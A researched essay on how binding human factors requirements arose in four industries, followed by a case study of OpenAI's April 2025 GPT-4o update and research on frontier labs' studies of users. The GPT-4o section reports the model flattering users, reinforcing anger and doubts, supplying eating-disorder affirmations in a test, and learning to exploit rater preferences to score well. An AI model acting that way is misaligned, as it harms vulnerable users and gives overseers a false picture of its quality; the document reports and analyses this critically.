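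## Which forces drove the change: accidents, regulators and buyers, or professional bodies

The military, nuclear, aviation and medical device industries all eventually got binding requirements for human factors work, but some took far longer than others. The NRC issued a design rule less than three years after Three Mile Island. The US military set a standard for all its equipment about two decades after it had good evidence, and the FAA issued its rule on pilot error about two decades after the Nagoya crash.

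| | Military equipment | Nuclear control rooms | Airliner cockpits | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First solid evidence | Pilot-error reports, 1947 | Study of five control rooms, 1976 | FAA team's report, 1996 | Recall study, 1990 |
| Triggering event | No accident; missile contracts of the 1950s | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Nagoya crash, 1994 | Anesthesia accident and hearings, about 1984 |
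| First binding requirement | Missile exhibit, 1957; standard for all equipment, 1968 | Rule for new control rooms, 1982 | European rule, 2006; US rule, 2013 | Design controls, 1996 |
| Years from evidence to requirement | 10 and 21 | 5 | 10 and 17 | 7 |
| Years from trigger to requirement | Not applicable | Under 3 | 12 and 19 | About 12 |
| Who could refuse the product | The service buying it | NRC | European authority or FAA | FDA |
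| What was later lost | The standard for contractors' analyses and tests, 1996 to 2011 | The NRC's research program, for some years after the mid-1980s | Any human factors review of MCAS on the 737 MAX | Little; the FDA now asks for less from makers of some simple devices |

The dates are partly a matter of judgment. The 1947 reports were about cockpits, so the count for American civil aviation could fairly be 66 years instead of 17. The FDA's 1996 regulation never mentions human factors, so a strict reader might count to 2026, when the usability clause became binding. But the nuclear case is the fastest whether the count starts with the evidence or with the accident.

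### Accidents that changed rules, and accidents that did not

Three Mile Island brought quick changes because the control room studies and the military standard already existed, and every commercial reactor needed a license from the same agency. The accident gave that agency a reason to use the studies and the standard. After Nagoya, regulators and industry first had to agree on how to judge whether a cockpit made errors more likely.

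Other accidents had less effect. The FDA did not cite the Therac-25 overdoses as a reason for regulating design, and the infusion pump reports produced guidance but no regulation. *Organizational Context of Human Factors* (Perrow, 1982) gives a more extreme example from the US Navy, which developed a high-pressure steam propulsion system without any human factors engineers and had about seven explosions a year as a result.

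Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, thought organizations could ignore such failures because operators were the ones who suffered from them. Operators live with a bad design every day, but everyone else regards their complaints as self-serving. The designer probably never hears about the trouble, and top managers may hear of it only after they have awarded the next contract. If no equipment has broken, investigators tend to conclude that the operator made a mistake. Perrow contrasted this with the airline industry, where customers can choose another aircraft, outsiders investigate crashes and victims can sue.

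His explanation fits the infusion pumps well. The FDA received reports of more deaths associated with pumps than the Nagoya crash caused, but the patients died one at a time. Three Mile Island and Nagoya were public events with independent investigations, which made it hard for the authorities not to act.

A public disaster is not essential, since the military wrote its human factors standards without one. An accident can bring a requirement forward by years, but only if some authority can impose it.

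### What a contract or a license can do that advice cannot

While Boeing was designing the 767, human factors specialists gave what Perrow calls exemplary early advice. Even so, the design of a cockpit radio receiver was nearly final and its knobs were still very hard to turn. A specialist pointed this out and said other cockpit knobs were easier, but the designers were not persuaded. They also rejected the specialist's tests, which found that only the stronger half of men and the strongest quarter of women could turn the knobs. They gave in only after the specialist measured the knobs on three earlier Boeing models and formally presented the figures. Boeing had already ordered the equipment, and people at the company estimated that the problem cost about half a million dollars.

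The specialist was right, worked for the company and had data, but still had to persuade the designers from scratch because nothing obliged them to agree. If a contract had set a maximum turning force, the supplier would have had to show that the knobs met it. A license works in much the same way. In both cases, the developer must prove that the design is acceptable to get paid or to get permission to sell. Competitors must meet the same requirement, so a company that spends money on usable controls does not lose the sale to one that saves it.

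Government buyers have a further reason to write standards. An agency that invites competing bids has to keep its distance from the bidders, who know more than it does about what is technically possible. According to *A Moving Target* (Grudin, 2012), a history of human-computer interaction, agencies promoted ergonomic standards partly to get around this problem, because they could require compliance in a contract. By 1986 a government-sponsored set of guidelines for computer interfaces had grown to 944 items but still left out icons, pull-down menus and the mouse. Its compilers, Sid Smith and Jane Mosier, foresaw that buyers would have to specify ready-made interface styles and design processes instead of individual features. The NRC came to a similar conclusion about control rooms eight years later.

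Buyers' power to refuse a product does little if they don't want to refuse. Perrow held customers, including the military, ultimately responsible for neglecting human factors. Years passed between a specification and a delivery, and naval officers changed posts every two or three years, so the person who approved a design was seldom there when it failed. He recommended that contracts require certification of human factors work and that a human factors engineer sign off on relevant designs. He also wanted operators to be able to mail in anonymous reports on their equipment. These proposals are sensible, but Perrow admitted that most of his analysis of how organizations influence designers was conjecture, and that he knew of no systematic evidence or even good case studies.

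### Professional societies: founders or suppliers?

In July 1949, ten British scientists from different disciplines who studied human work agreed to form a group to exchange ideas. On September 27 they founded the Ergonomics Research Society at the Admiralty in London. Waterson and Sell (2006), in *Recurrent themes and developments in the history of the Ergonomics Society*, trace the society to wartime teams in which psychologists, physiologists and engineers worked on the same military problems. It was a research club, and as late as 1958 its council wanted no more than 200 members. Hywel Murrell, the founder who proposed the word "ergonomics", later recalled that none of the founders had envisaged a professional ergonomist.

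The society's clearest attempt to obtain a mandate failed. In the early 1970s its members lobbied to include ergonomics in Britain's new workplace safety law, but the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 hardly mentioned it. A speaker at the society's annual lecture the next year suggested that this was because ergonomics did not belong to any established occupation. Industrial doctors, occupational hygienists, safety inspectors and union officials each had a recognized role in health at work, and none of them was necessarily interested in ergonomics.

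The society had more success when others had already decided they needed its knowledge. It gave evidence to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, after Three Mile Island had made control rooms a public concern. By 1995 its members sat on 36 national or international standards committees, on subjects from farm equipment to control rooms. Waterson and Sell attribute much of this work to changes in health and safety legislation, and some to consumer law and new computer technology. The committees in turn influenced what companies had to do in practice.

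The American dates point the same way. Two local groups in Southern California, one of them an association of aeromedical engineers, began planning a national society in 1955, with help from Paul Fitts and others. They founded the Human Factors Society in Tulsa on September 25, 1957, alongside a Navy conference on human engineering. The Air Force had dated its first missile exhibit August 1, eight weeks earlier. In its own history, the society, now the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), writes that the government put human factors into its procurement contracts, that this led industry to use specialists, and that the specialists gradually moved into nonmilitary work. It does not claim to have brought about the requirements itself. This account is fairly convincing because a professional body has good reason to exaggerate its own influence.

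Certification came later still, after the military and the NRC had both written their first requirements. The British society introduced professional qualifications in 1985, and in the United States a separate Board of Certification in Professional Ergonomics dates from 1990. A European register admitted its first ergonomists in 1994, after some British members had complained that it required expertise in too many disciplines.

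Without a mandate, the specialists' jobs were insecure. In 1960 more than 200 British firms sent representatives to a government conference on ergonomics in industry, and several large companies had ergonomics departments in that decade. When the economy worsened in the 1970s, EMI and British Steel closed or reduced theirs. Waterson and Sell report that companies making cuts often started with areas such as ergonomics. Paul Branton, a prominent member of the society, concluded that many firms did not consider ergonomics essential.

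These dates may understate the profession's contribution, because individual specialists could have influence without their societies. Peter Carstensen, for example, showed the military standard to the anesthesia committee, though he worked for the regulator. The societies trained people, kept research circulating and helped write technical text, which made a requirement easier to adopt once an authority wanted one.

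### The ergonomics rule that Congress repealed

A failed mandate helps test these explanations. On November 14, 2000, in the last weeks of the Clinton administration, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued a rule that required employers to deal with musculoskeletal disorders, such as back injuries from lifting and carpal tunnel syndrome from repeated hand movements. According to OSHA's *Ergonomics Program* (2001), the rule took effect on January 16, 2001. The Senate voted against it on March 6 and the House on March 7, and President George W. Bush signed the repeal on March 20, before the October deadline for employers to comply.

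The rule failed despite evidence supporting it. OSHA expected it to protect workers from 4.6 million musculoskeletal disorders in its first ten years, according to Truckinginfo's *House Goes Along With Senate Vote on Ergonomics Rules*. In January 2001, a panel of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, published a review requested by Congress. The panel estimated that about a million Americans a year took time off work because of such disorders in the back, arms or hands. It concluded that heavy lifting, repetitive or forceful movement and other physical demands at work contributed to these disorders, and that well-designed programs could reduce the risk.

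The Bush administration nevertheless described the injuries as ones "whose cause is subject to considerable debate", according to Relias Media's *In a flash, Congress kills ergo legislation, ending decade of OSHA action*. The claim had some basis, because people also strain their backs and wrists at home, and it is often hard to tell what caused a particular worker's injury. But the panel had examined the pattern across many workers, which matters more for deciding whether to have a rule.

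Opponents had stronger arguments about the rule's cost and reach. It would have covered 102 million workers at a cost of about $4.5 billion a year, according to Plumbing & Mechanical's *Congress Kills OSHA Ergonomic Rules* (2001). If that figure and OSHA's forecast of injuries were both right, the rule would have cost just under $10,000 for each disorder prevented. Senator Don Nickles, who led the case for repeal, put the cost at more than $100 billion a year, which would make it over $200,000 per disorder.

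In the Senate debate, printed in the Congressional Record, Nickles also objected that the rule compensated injured workers more generously than most states' systems did. He argued that only elected legislators should make such a change. Senator James Jeffords accepted that the injuries were a serious problem, but called the rule vague and unworkable. He pointed out that repetitive stress injuries had already fallen by 22% in five years, which he took as a sign that employers could reduce them without the rule.

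The Senate voted 56 to 44 to repeal the ergonomics standard, with all 50 Republicans and six Democrats in favor. The House followed by 223 to 206, with 16 Democrats in support, according to EHS Today's *Ergonomics Standard Dead With House Vote* (2001). The repeal was the first successful use of the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which lets a simple majority in Congress cancel a recent regulation without the usual opportunities for delay. The act also bars an agency from reissuing a rule in "substantially the same form" unless Congress passes a new law. Elaine Chao, the labor secretary, had promised a comprehensive approach that might include new rulemaking, but OSHA went on to rely on voluntary guidelines for particular industries.

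So a large body of evidence, an established profession and a willing regulator were not enough, probably partly because the rule had so many opponents. It applied to employers across most of the economy, and ISHN's *It’s all over for OSHA’s ergo rule* reports that a coalition of 51 industry trade groups campaigned against it. Boeing or a pump manufacturer needs approval before it can sell a product, but a grocery store does not need OSHA's approval to stack shelves. OSHA would therefore have had to enforce the rule in workplaces that were already operating, and many employers would have had to pay to change established jobs.

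The ergonomics rule might also have failed because it had no single dramatic accident behind it, because it included an unusual compensation scheme, or because it reached Congress just after the White House had changed parties. The military succeeded without such an accident, which suggests that the missing accident mattered less than the missing point of approval, but this comparison rests on only two cases.

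European experience shows that human factors can be regulated. Since 1993 Britain has had regulations on manual handling and work with display screens, which implement European directives. According to Waterson and Sell, the directives were meant to give businesses in different countries the same standards so that they could compete fairly.

### How software firms came to hire psychologists

Companies took up human-computer interaction, the study and design of how people use computers, with hardly any mandate to do so. Until about 1980, most people who operated computers did so because their jobs required it, and their employers could train them. Human factors specialists tried to make this skilled work faster and more reliable. Then personal computers became affordable, and companies began selling software to people who had little or no training and did not have to buy it. Grudin calls this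 "discretionary use". Computer and telephone companies hired experimental psychologists to learn what these customers would find usable.

The new field started out close to human factors. The Human Factors Society cosponsored its first major conference in 1983, which drew more than 1,000 people, but never did so again. Most of the psychologists there had come to computing after their degrees and did not know the human factors literature. Some of their leaders also wanted to keep their distance from it. In 1985 Allen Newell and Stuart Card wrote that classical human factors had "all the earmarks of second-class status", and proposed to escape it by making the psychology of interfaces a hard science. Perrow had described the same low status three years earlier but warned specialists against responding with ever more numbers. He thought they needed visible support from top management.

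Customers ultimately did more for the new field's standing than either remedy. Apple's Macintosh, with its windows, icons and mouse, succeeded once the hardware was powerful enough, and ease of use became a selling point. Psychologists' elaborate models of expert performance had less influence, and companies turned to quicker, rougher tests to find a satisfactory design in the time available.

Software firms met only some of the five tests of a formal place. They had specialists, some of whom worked early enough to change designs. But the firms did not have to meet any outside requirement or show anyone their evidence, and nobody outside could stop a release. Managers could ignore a finding if they expected the product to sell anyway.

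The market also rewarded some kinds of usability more than others. In 1986 Edwin Hutchins, James Hollan and Donald Norman wrote that they would not be surprised if experts worked more slowly with graphical interfaces than with typed commands. Any such slowness hardly affected sales, because most buyers in a fast-growing market were beginners. First impressions matter much less for an infusion pump, because a hospital buys it, a nurse has to use it, and its worst flaw may appear only once in several thousand infusions. Even though people choose their own stoves, manufacturers went on selling stoves with confusing knob layouts for decades, probably because few customers test the burners in the shop.

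### Weighing the explanations

The main force in these cases appears to have been an authority that could refuse the product, and each of the four lasting mandates had one. The authority acted when failures became its own problem, through a public accident, a count of recalls or the difficulty of managing many missile contractors. The state of the research then affected how soon it could write a usable requirement. Accidents mainly influenced when authorities acted, and professional bodies mainly supplied people and text. Liability seems to have mattered less. Perrow lists lawsuits among the pressures on aircraft makers, but court judgments did not lead the military, the NRC, the FAA or the FDA to adopt their requirements, as far as their own explanations show.

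Perrow's paper suggests a rival explanation, that human factors does best where operators are powerful. Airline pilots have high status and a union that does its own crash investigations, and Perrow suspected that this was one reason aircraft companies respected human factors engineers more than most industries did. Pilots' power may well explain everyday practice at those companies, but it does not explain the order in which the mandates arrived, because nuclear plant operators, whom Perrow describes as poorly paid and low in status, got a binding rule three decades before American pilots did. Pilots' influence might even have made a rule seem less urgent.

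New technology is a more serious rival explanation. Missiles, automated cockpits and software-controlled medical devices reached their industries shortly before the requirements did. They created errors that older rules did not cover and gave designers a fresh start. Perhaps authorities would have acted at about the same time whatever the accidents and recall studies had shown. Control rooms fit this explanation less well, since the NRC was first concerned with panels of conventional meters and switches.

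The four cases are also not independent. The investigators of Three Mile Island judged its panels against military criteria, and the FDA's program began with a copy of the same military standard. Once the military, a powerful buyer, had paid for the research and written it down, later authorities could use it. The military case is therefore unusually important, and the four successes are weaker evidence than four separate inventions would be.

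Choosing cases because they succeeded is also a problem. Many industries have regulators that can refuse products, and if most of those regulators have never adopted a human factors requirement, that power explains much less than it seems to here. The stoves, Britain's 1974 act and the repealed ergonomics rule are useful failures, but they differ from the successes in many ways at once. Official records are also biased, because agencies give the reasons that best defend a rule, which may not be the reasons they adopted it. A fairer test would take every industry that had a licensing authority or a dominant buyer in 1950, including those with no famous accident, and count how many require human factors work today.

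## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: an interaction failure at a frontier AI lab

In April 2025, a company could release a new version of a chatbot without the outside approval that a new airliner or infusion pump needs before it goes on sale. On April 24, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. Four days later, the company began withdrawing the update because it had made the model sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

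OpenAI explained the episode twice. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on April 29 and said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called this account "relatively thin". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on May 2. It described the training, the tests and the decision to launch, and disclosed that some of the company's own testers had had doubts. No outside investigator has checked either account, but the second is fairly credible because much of it is unflattering to OpenAI.

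### What changed in training

OpenAI trains a model that has already learned from a large body of text on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, the company scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

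The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Suppose a man asks ChatGPT about his plan to put his savings into a restaurant. A candid answer points out that the rent is too high, and a flattering one praises his courage. The scores and weights below are invented, because OpenAI did not publish the real ones:

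| Answer | Main signal | User ratings | Total if ratings count for 10% | Total if ratings count for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

With the larger weight on ratings, training favors the flattering answer, although neither answer has changed.

The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that in combination they may have made the model more sycophantic. The American cockpit rule requires manufacturers to consider equipment in combination for much the same reason. OpenAI tested the combined model, but not for sycophancy.

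### What the tests showed and why the update shipped

Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared prompts without live users. These covered subjects such as math, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, a live comparison in which a small number of users tried the new model, and they seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, though the company also tested answers to questions about suicide and health.

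Expert testers also talked to the model, in what OpenAI informally called "vibe checks". Some reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but nobody had told the testers to look for it, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

The company therefore had to choose between good numbers and a few testers' impressions. It chose the numbers, and a week later said this was "the wrong call". The mistake is understandable, because the testers could not say how large the problem was or whom it might hurt. Boeing's designers had at first rejected even a specialist's test results on the 767's radio knobs.

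### What users saw

OpenAI acknowledged that the updated model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a test, reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied them. The user was not ill, so the test shows what the model would write but is not evidence of an injury.

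The update reached all users by Friday, April 25. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. This change quickly reduced the problem. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

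A manufacturer could not withdraw a stove or a cockpit as quickly as OpenAI withdrew the update. The ability to withdraw a model quickly also makes it tempting to launch first and see what happens, and hundreds of millions of people had access to this one before OpenAI acted.

### The measurement that was missing

The model had learned to produce answers that scored well, and it did well on the measures that OpenAI consulted before launch. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes a description of sycophantic models as ones that may "exploit quirks in the human evaluators to look preferable". The failure was in the interaction rather than in a broken part of the model, because the harm depended on who was talking to it. Praise that is harmless to someone sharing a birthday poem can be dangerous to someone who believes that strangers are controlling his thoughts. Unlike a cook who turns the wrong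 knob, this user may get exactly what he wanted and give the answer a thumbs-up.

OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Such a test could, for example, give the model a bad plan from an enthusiastic user and check whether it mentions the flaw. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance and "mirroring", but had not made this work part of its launch process.

The company also lacked a good measure of what happened to users over time. A person rates an answer within seconds, while the man with the restaurant may not see the effects of bad advice for a year. A medical device validation test deals with this by checking whether the nurse delivered the right dose. An equivalent test for open-ended conversations is just as necessary but harder to design, because they have no obvious correct result.

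The live comparison also could not have detected rare harm. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. By the formula used earlier for medical devices, a random sample would need about 4,300 users for a 95% chance of including at least one of them. That person's ratings would barely change the average, and might well be favorable.

### From a promise to standard tests

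In its May account, OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems, including deception, unreliability and problems with personality, as grounds to block a launch. It would do so based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. Before this, it had used its tests for problems such as hallucination and deception mainly to track progress.

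The promise could not help OpenAI catch problems for which it had no adequate test. On August 15, 2025, three and a half months later, the company released a version of GPT-5, its next main model. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which OpenAI published on October 27, reports that the company later tested that version on more than 1,000 difficult conversations related to mental health. It behaved as OpenAI wanted in only 27% of them, and a revised version did so in 92%. OpenAI chose the conversations because models were likely to fail on them, so the 27% figure is a poor guide to how the model behaved in ordinary use.

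OpenAI had also written the standard, trained the model to meet it and scored the result, so a high score could again mean only that the model had learned to meet the target. Ratings by psychiatrists and psychologists are a better check. These experts compared more than 1,800 answers and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o, depending on the subject. But OpenAI recruited them, and they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

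The October publication also estimated how many users might be at risk. Platformer, a technology newsletter, converted the percentages into numbers of people, using OpenAI's figure of more than 800 million weekly users:

| Possible sign in a given week | Share of users | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
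| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so the numbers cannot be added together. OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially and that detecting such rare conversations means accepting some false alarms. Many of these people would have been unwell without ChatGPT, so the figures are not evidence that it caused anyone's distress. But they mean that a fault affecting only users in crisis could still reach a very large number of people.

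On the same day, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. The tests already covered suicide and self-harm. *An update on our mental health-related work*, which OpenAI published in February 2026, describes new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. The company had already identified long conversations as a weak point for its safeguards, and a test with one question and one answer cannot reveal a danger that builds up over weeks.

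OpenAI later introduced "safety summaries", which help a model recognize risks that become clear only over time. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries, so ratings from those chats would have given the company no reason to add them.

OpenAI kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT after withdrawing the April update, but removed it when it introduced GPT-5 in August 2025. Within days, the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers after protests from people who had grown attached to it. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. The protests were hard to interpret because users may defend a model that helps them or one they have come to depend on too much.

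### The lawsuits

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. Strict product liability can make a company responsible for a defective product even if the company was not careless. In their complaint, the parents say that ChatGPT had become his "confidant and therapist", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. They argue that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations, as it does when users ask for copyrighted material. OpenAI replied that the boy's misuse of the platform had caused his actions, Kang (2025) reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*.

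Seven more suits followed in November, four of them over suicides. The suits allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o prematurely despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune, 2025). In December the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman whose son had killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified the son's paranoid delusions and directed them at his mother (Fortune, 2025).

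These suits mostly concern GPT-4o over the many months people used it, not just the version that OpenAI withdrew after a few days. Proving that the model caused a death is difficult. So many people with suicidal thoughts use ChatGPT that some would die by suicide even if it had no effect on them. A transcript in which the model encourages a particular person is much stronger evidence than the timing of a death, but a court still has to weigh it against everything else in that person's life. OpenAI has asked the public to reserve judgment, saying that initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances.

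In February, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) approved a request to coordinate twelve of the California cases. OpenAI supported the request, while Adam Raine's father and one other plaintiff opposed it. By December 1 there were 33 coordinated suits, and the two sides were still disputing whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would protect the company from strict product liability. In an earlier case against another chatbot company, Character.AI, a federal court let claims of defective design proceed, but the parties settled before it ruled on their merits (Mondaq), so the case did not resolve the question.

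A separate federal suit concerns the death of Adams's son. In April 2026, a judge refused to halt that suit in favor of the state proceedings (Daily Journal, 2026).

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. The states also cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to keep them engaged. OpenAI's accounts support a less sinister explanation, that it relied on a flawed measure of what users wanted. But a company that rewards a model for pleasing people may make them more dependent on the model without intending to.

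### The five tests before and after

| Test | April 2025 | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Written requirement | The Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, but no launch depended on it | OpenAI's own commitment to block launches over behavior problems |
| Evidence | General tests and user ratings | Added tests for emotional reliance and mental health emergencies, with sycophancy tests promised |
| Power to refuse | OpenAI's management | Still OpenAI's management |
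| Specialists | Experienced model designers, who could only advise | Also more than 170 clinicians, as advisers |
| Timing | Hands-on testing after training | Clinicians also write model answers and help define good behavior |

The most definite new requirement is the longer list of standard tests. But OpenAI's October announcement did not give a passing score, and the company can change the list, the tests or the consequences of failing them. State laws on companion chatbots impose some duties, but the commitments of May and October 2025 depend on OpenAI to keep them. Like the first crane maker described earlier, the company faces no outsider who can stop a release.

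Courts can order a company to pay damages or change its conduct, but usually only after someone has been hurt. The attorneys general may also give voluntary promises some legal force. They allege, among other failings, that OpenAI did not keep a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. If that argument succeeds, breaking a public safety promise could become expensive, though a cautious company might respond by promising less.

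## How much frontier AI labs study the people who use their models

OpenAI's research on emotional reliance played no part in the launch tests for the GPT-4o update. Counts of published papers suggest that such research is rare. The labs' own studies of their users, some of them very large, suggest that the counts understate it, but few of these studies have an obvious way to influence release decisions.

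### Three counts of published papers

Researchers have counted safety papers in three different ways. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted them by research approach. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) searched them for particular topics. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) looked at the papers' methods and evidence.

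| | Delaney and colleagues | Strauss and colleagues | Silva |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose papers | Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI | The same three, Meta, Microsoft and six US universities | Anyone's, at ten academic conferences |
| Period | January 2022 to July 2024 | January 2020 to March 2025 | 2020 to 2025 |
| Safety papers | 80 | 1,178 | 2,182 |
| Result | 39% on human feedback, and no category for human-AI interaction | 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers on high-stakes uses | 1.1% with human studies |

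The percentages measure different things, so they cannot show a trend. None of Delaney and colleagues' eleven categories is for research on users, partly because of their definition. They looked for work that makes large-scale accidents or misuse less likely, and deliberately excluded research on systems already in use and on the settings in which people use them.

Delaney and colleagues' largest category is research on human feedback, with 31 papers. This research involves people, but the raters who compare a model's answers only provide data for training it, and the researchers don't have to track what happens to someone who acts on the preferred answer. Delaney and colleagues point out that this work also makes models more useful, which gives companies a commercial reason to do it.

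Strauss and colleagues used an OpenAI model to identify safety papers and searched titles and abstracts for words related to high-risk uses, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Their topics also included copyright and factual accuracy, so a paper could count toward the 4% without involving any users. A study of how programmers come to trust a coding assistant might not count. The universities did little better than the companies, so commercial incentives, which Strauss and colleagues emphasize, cannot be the whole explanation. Another is that only the companies have full records of what users ask and how the models reply.

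Silva mainly asked whether safety research deals with racism against Black people, and the figure for human studies is a by-product. A language model classified each paper from its title and abstract. About 24 of the safety papers had human studies, while the share among papers on AI ethics was 10.5%. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites a separate count in which about 9% of all papers at two of the same conferences involved data from human participants. Safety research therefore seems to include unusually few human studies, although the counts may define a human study differently.

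That finding covers only safety papers at these conferences, so it is a poor guide to what the labs do. The ten conferences include none on human-computer interaction, where many studies of users appear, and Silva also left out preprints, journals and company reports. Silva counted only 11 papers on tests for dangerous capabilities, though the leading labs routinely run such tests on major new models. If most of that work doesn't appear at the conferences, much of the labs' research on users probably doesn't either.

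Labs don't publish some of their research. Delaney and colleagues note that a lab may want to keep a useful technique from competitors, or may not want to spend time writing a paper. Some of the labs' trials with people appear in system cards, the reports in which labs describe their tests of a new model, but Strauss and colleagues excluded these reports.

### What the labs have learned about their users

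OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied the emotional effects of using ChatGPT. *Investigating affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) combined an automated search of more than three million conversations for emotional cues, a survey of more than 4,000 users, and a 28-day randomized trial with nearly 1,000 participants. In the trial, the researchers assigned people to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations, then measured changes in loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

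Very heavy users reported more signs of dependence, both in the trial and in ordinary use. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, so an average across all users would not describe them well. But the trial is weaker evidence on whether ChatGPT makes people lonely than its size suggests. Participants decided how much to talk, so those who were already lonely may have talked more, and there was no comparison group without a chatbot. The trial did randomly assign participants to voice or text, so it could compare the effects of the two. The results were mixed, and depended on people's emotional state at the start and how long they used the chatbot.

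In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's model, for a less visible harm they call disempowerment. They looked for exchanges that could distort the user's picture of reality, replace the user's value judgments with the model's, or lead users to act against their own values. Fewer than one conversation in 1,000 had severe potential for disempowerment, but the rate was higher on personal subjects such as relationships. In some cases Claude wrote an entire personal message and the user apparently sent it word for word.

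Users gave higher ratings to the conversations with more potential for disempowerment. User ratings had also been misleading in the GPT-4o update, at a different company. But the study could not establish harm, because conversation records do not show what people did next.

Personal conversations also make up a large part of chatbot use. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) found that more than 70% of consumer messages were unrelated to work.

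Some labs have permanent groups for this kind of research. Google has had one called People + AI Research since 2017. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team worked on Clio, a tool that uses a model to summarize and group conversations so staff can see patterns without reading individual chats. Strauss and colleagues objected in 2025 that Clio covered only people who used Anthropic's own app. It did not cover businesses that reach the model through its programming interface, and their products may lack the app's safeguards.

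### How an interaction evaluation differs from a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a method for scoring the answers. It is quick, cheap and easy to repeat on the next model. Ibrahim and colleagues, one of whom worked at OpenAI, classify most such tests as static because they score each answer in isolation. An interactive evaluation follows a conversation over several turns or days and examines how the exchange affects the user.

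A test with human volunteers is still static if they only rate single answers. An automated test can be interactive if a simulated user carries on a realistic conversation and researchers have checked the results against those from real people.

To test a model on the case of the man who wanted to put his savings into a restaurant, a benchmark could present his plan and score whether the model mentions the high rent. For an interaction evaluation, researchers could recruit people with their own business plans, randomly assign them to a candid or a more flattering version of the model, and let them return to it over a month. They would ask each person at the start and the end how likely the business was to fail, and record who sought a second opinion. The flattering version might pass the benchmark by mentioning the rent on the first day, but drop the objection over the following weeks as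 the man argued with it.

Ibrahim and colleagues propose three principles for designing such tests:

- Build the scenario around what users want and how they work with the model, since a person drafting a report with it behaves differently from one who is just chatting.
- Specify how a feature of the model could change its behavior, and how that behavior could change what a person believes, feels or does. Then measure the effect on the person.
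- Choose the form of human participation that suits the question.

Each way of studying users has drawbacks. Records of real conversations are realistic and numerous enough to include rare events, but they are private, and researchers can seldom use them to establish causes. Controlled trials are better for that, but they are expensive and somewhat artificial. Researchers also cannot ethically give people prone to delusions a model suspected of worsening them. Simulated users avoid that problem, but they can misrepresent real people, especially those from marginalized groups.

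Researchers can address this by checking the simulation against real people. In *Multi-turn evaluation of anthropomorphic behaviours in large language models* (2025), Ibrahim and researchers at Google DeepMind had simulated users talk to several models and looked for 14 humanlike behaviors, such as expressing empathy. A study with 1,101 people then confirmed that the behaviors predicted how humanlike a model seemed to its users. Most of the behaviors first appeared only after several turns, so a test with one question and one answer would have missed them.

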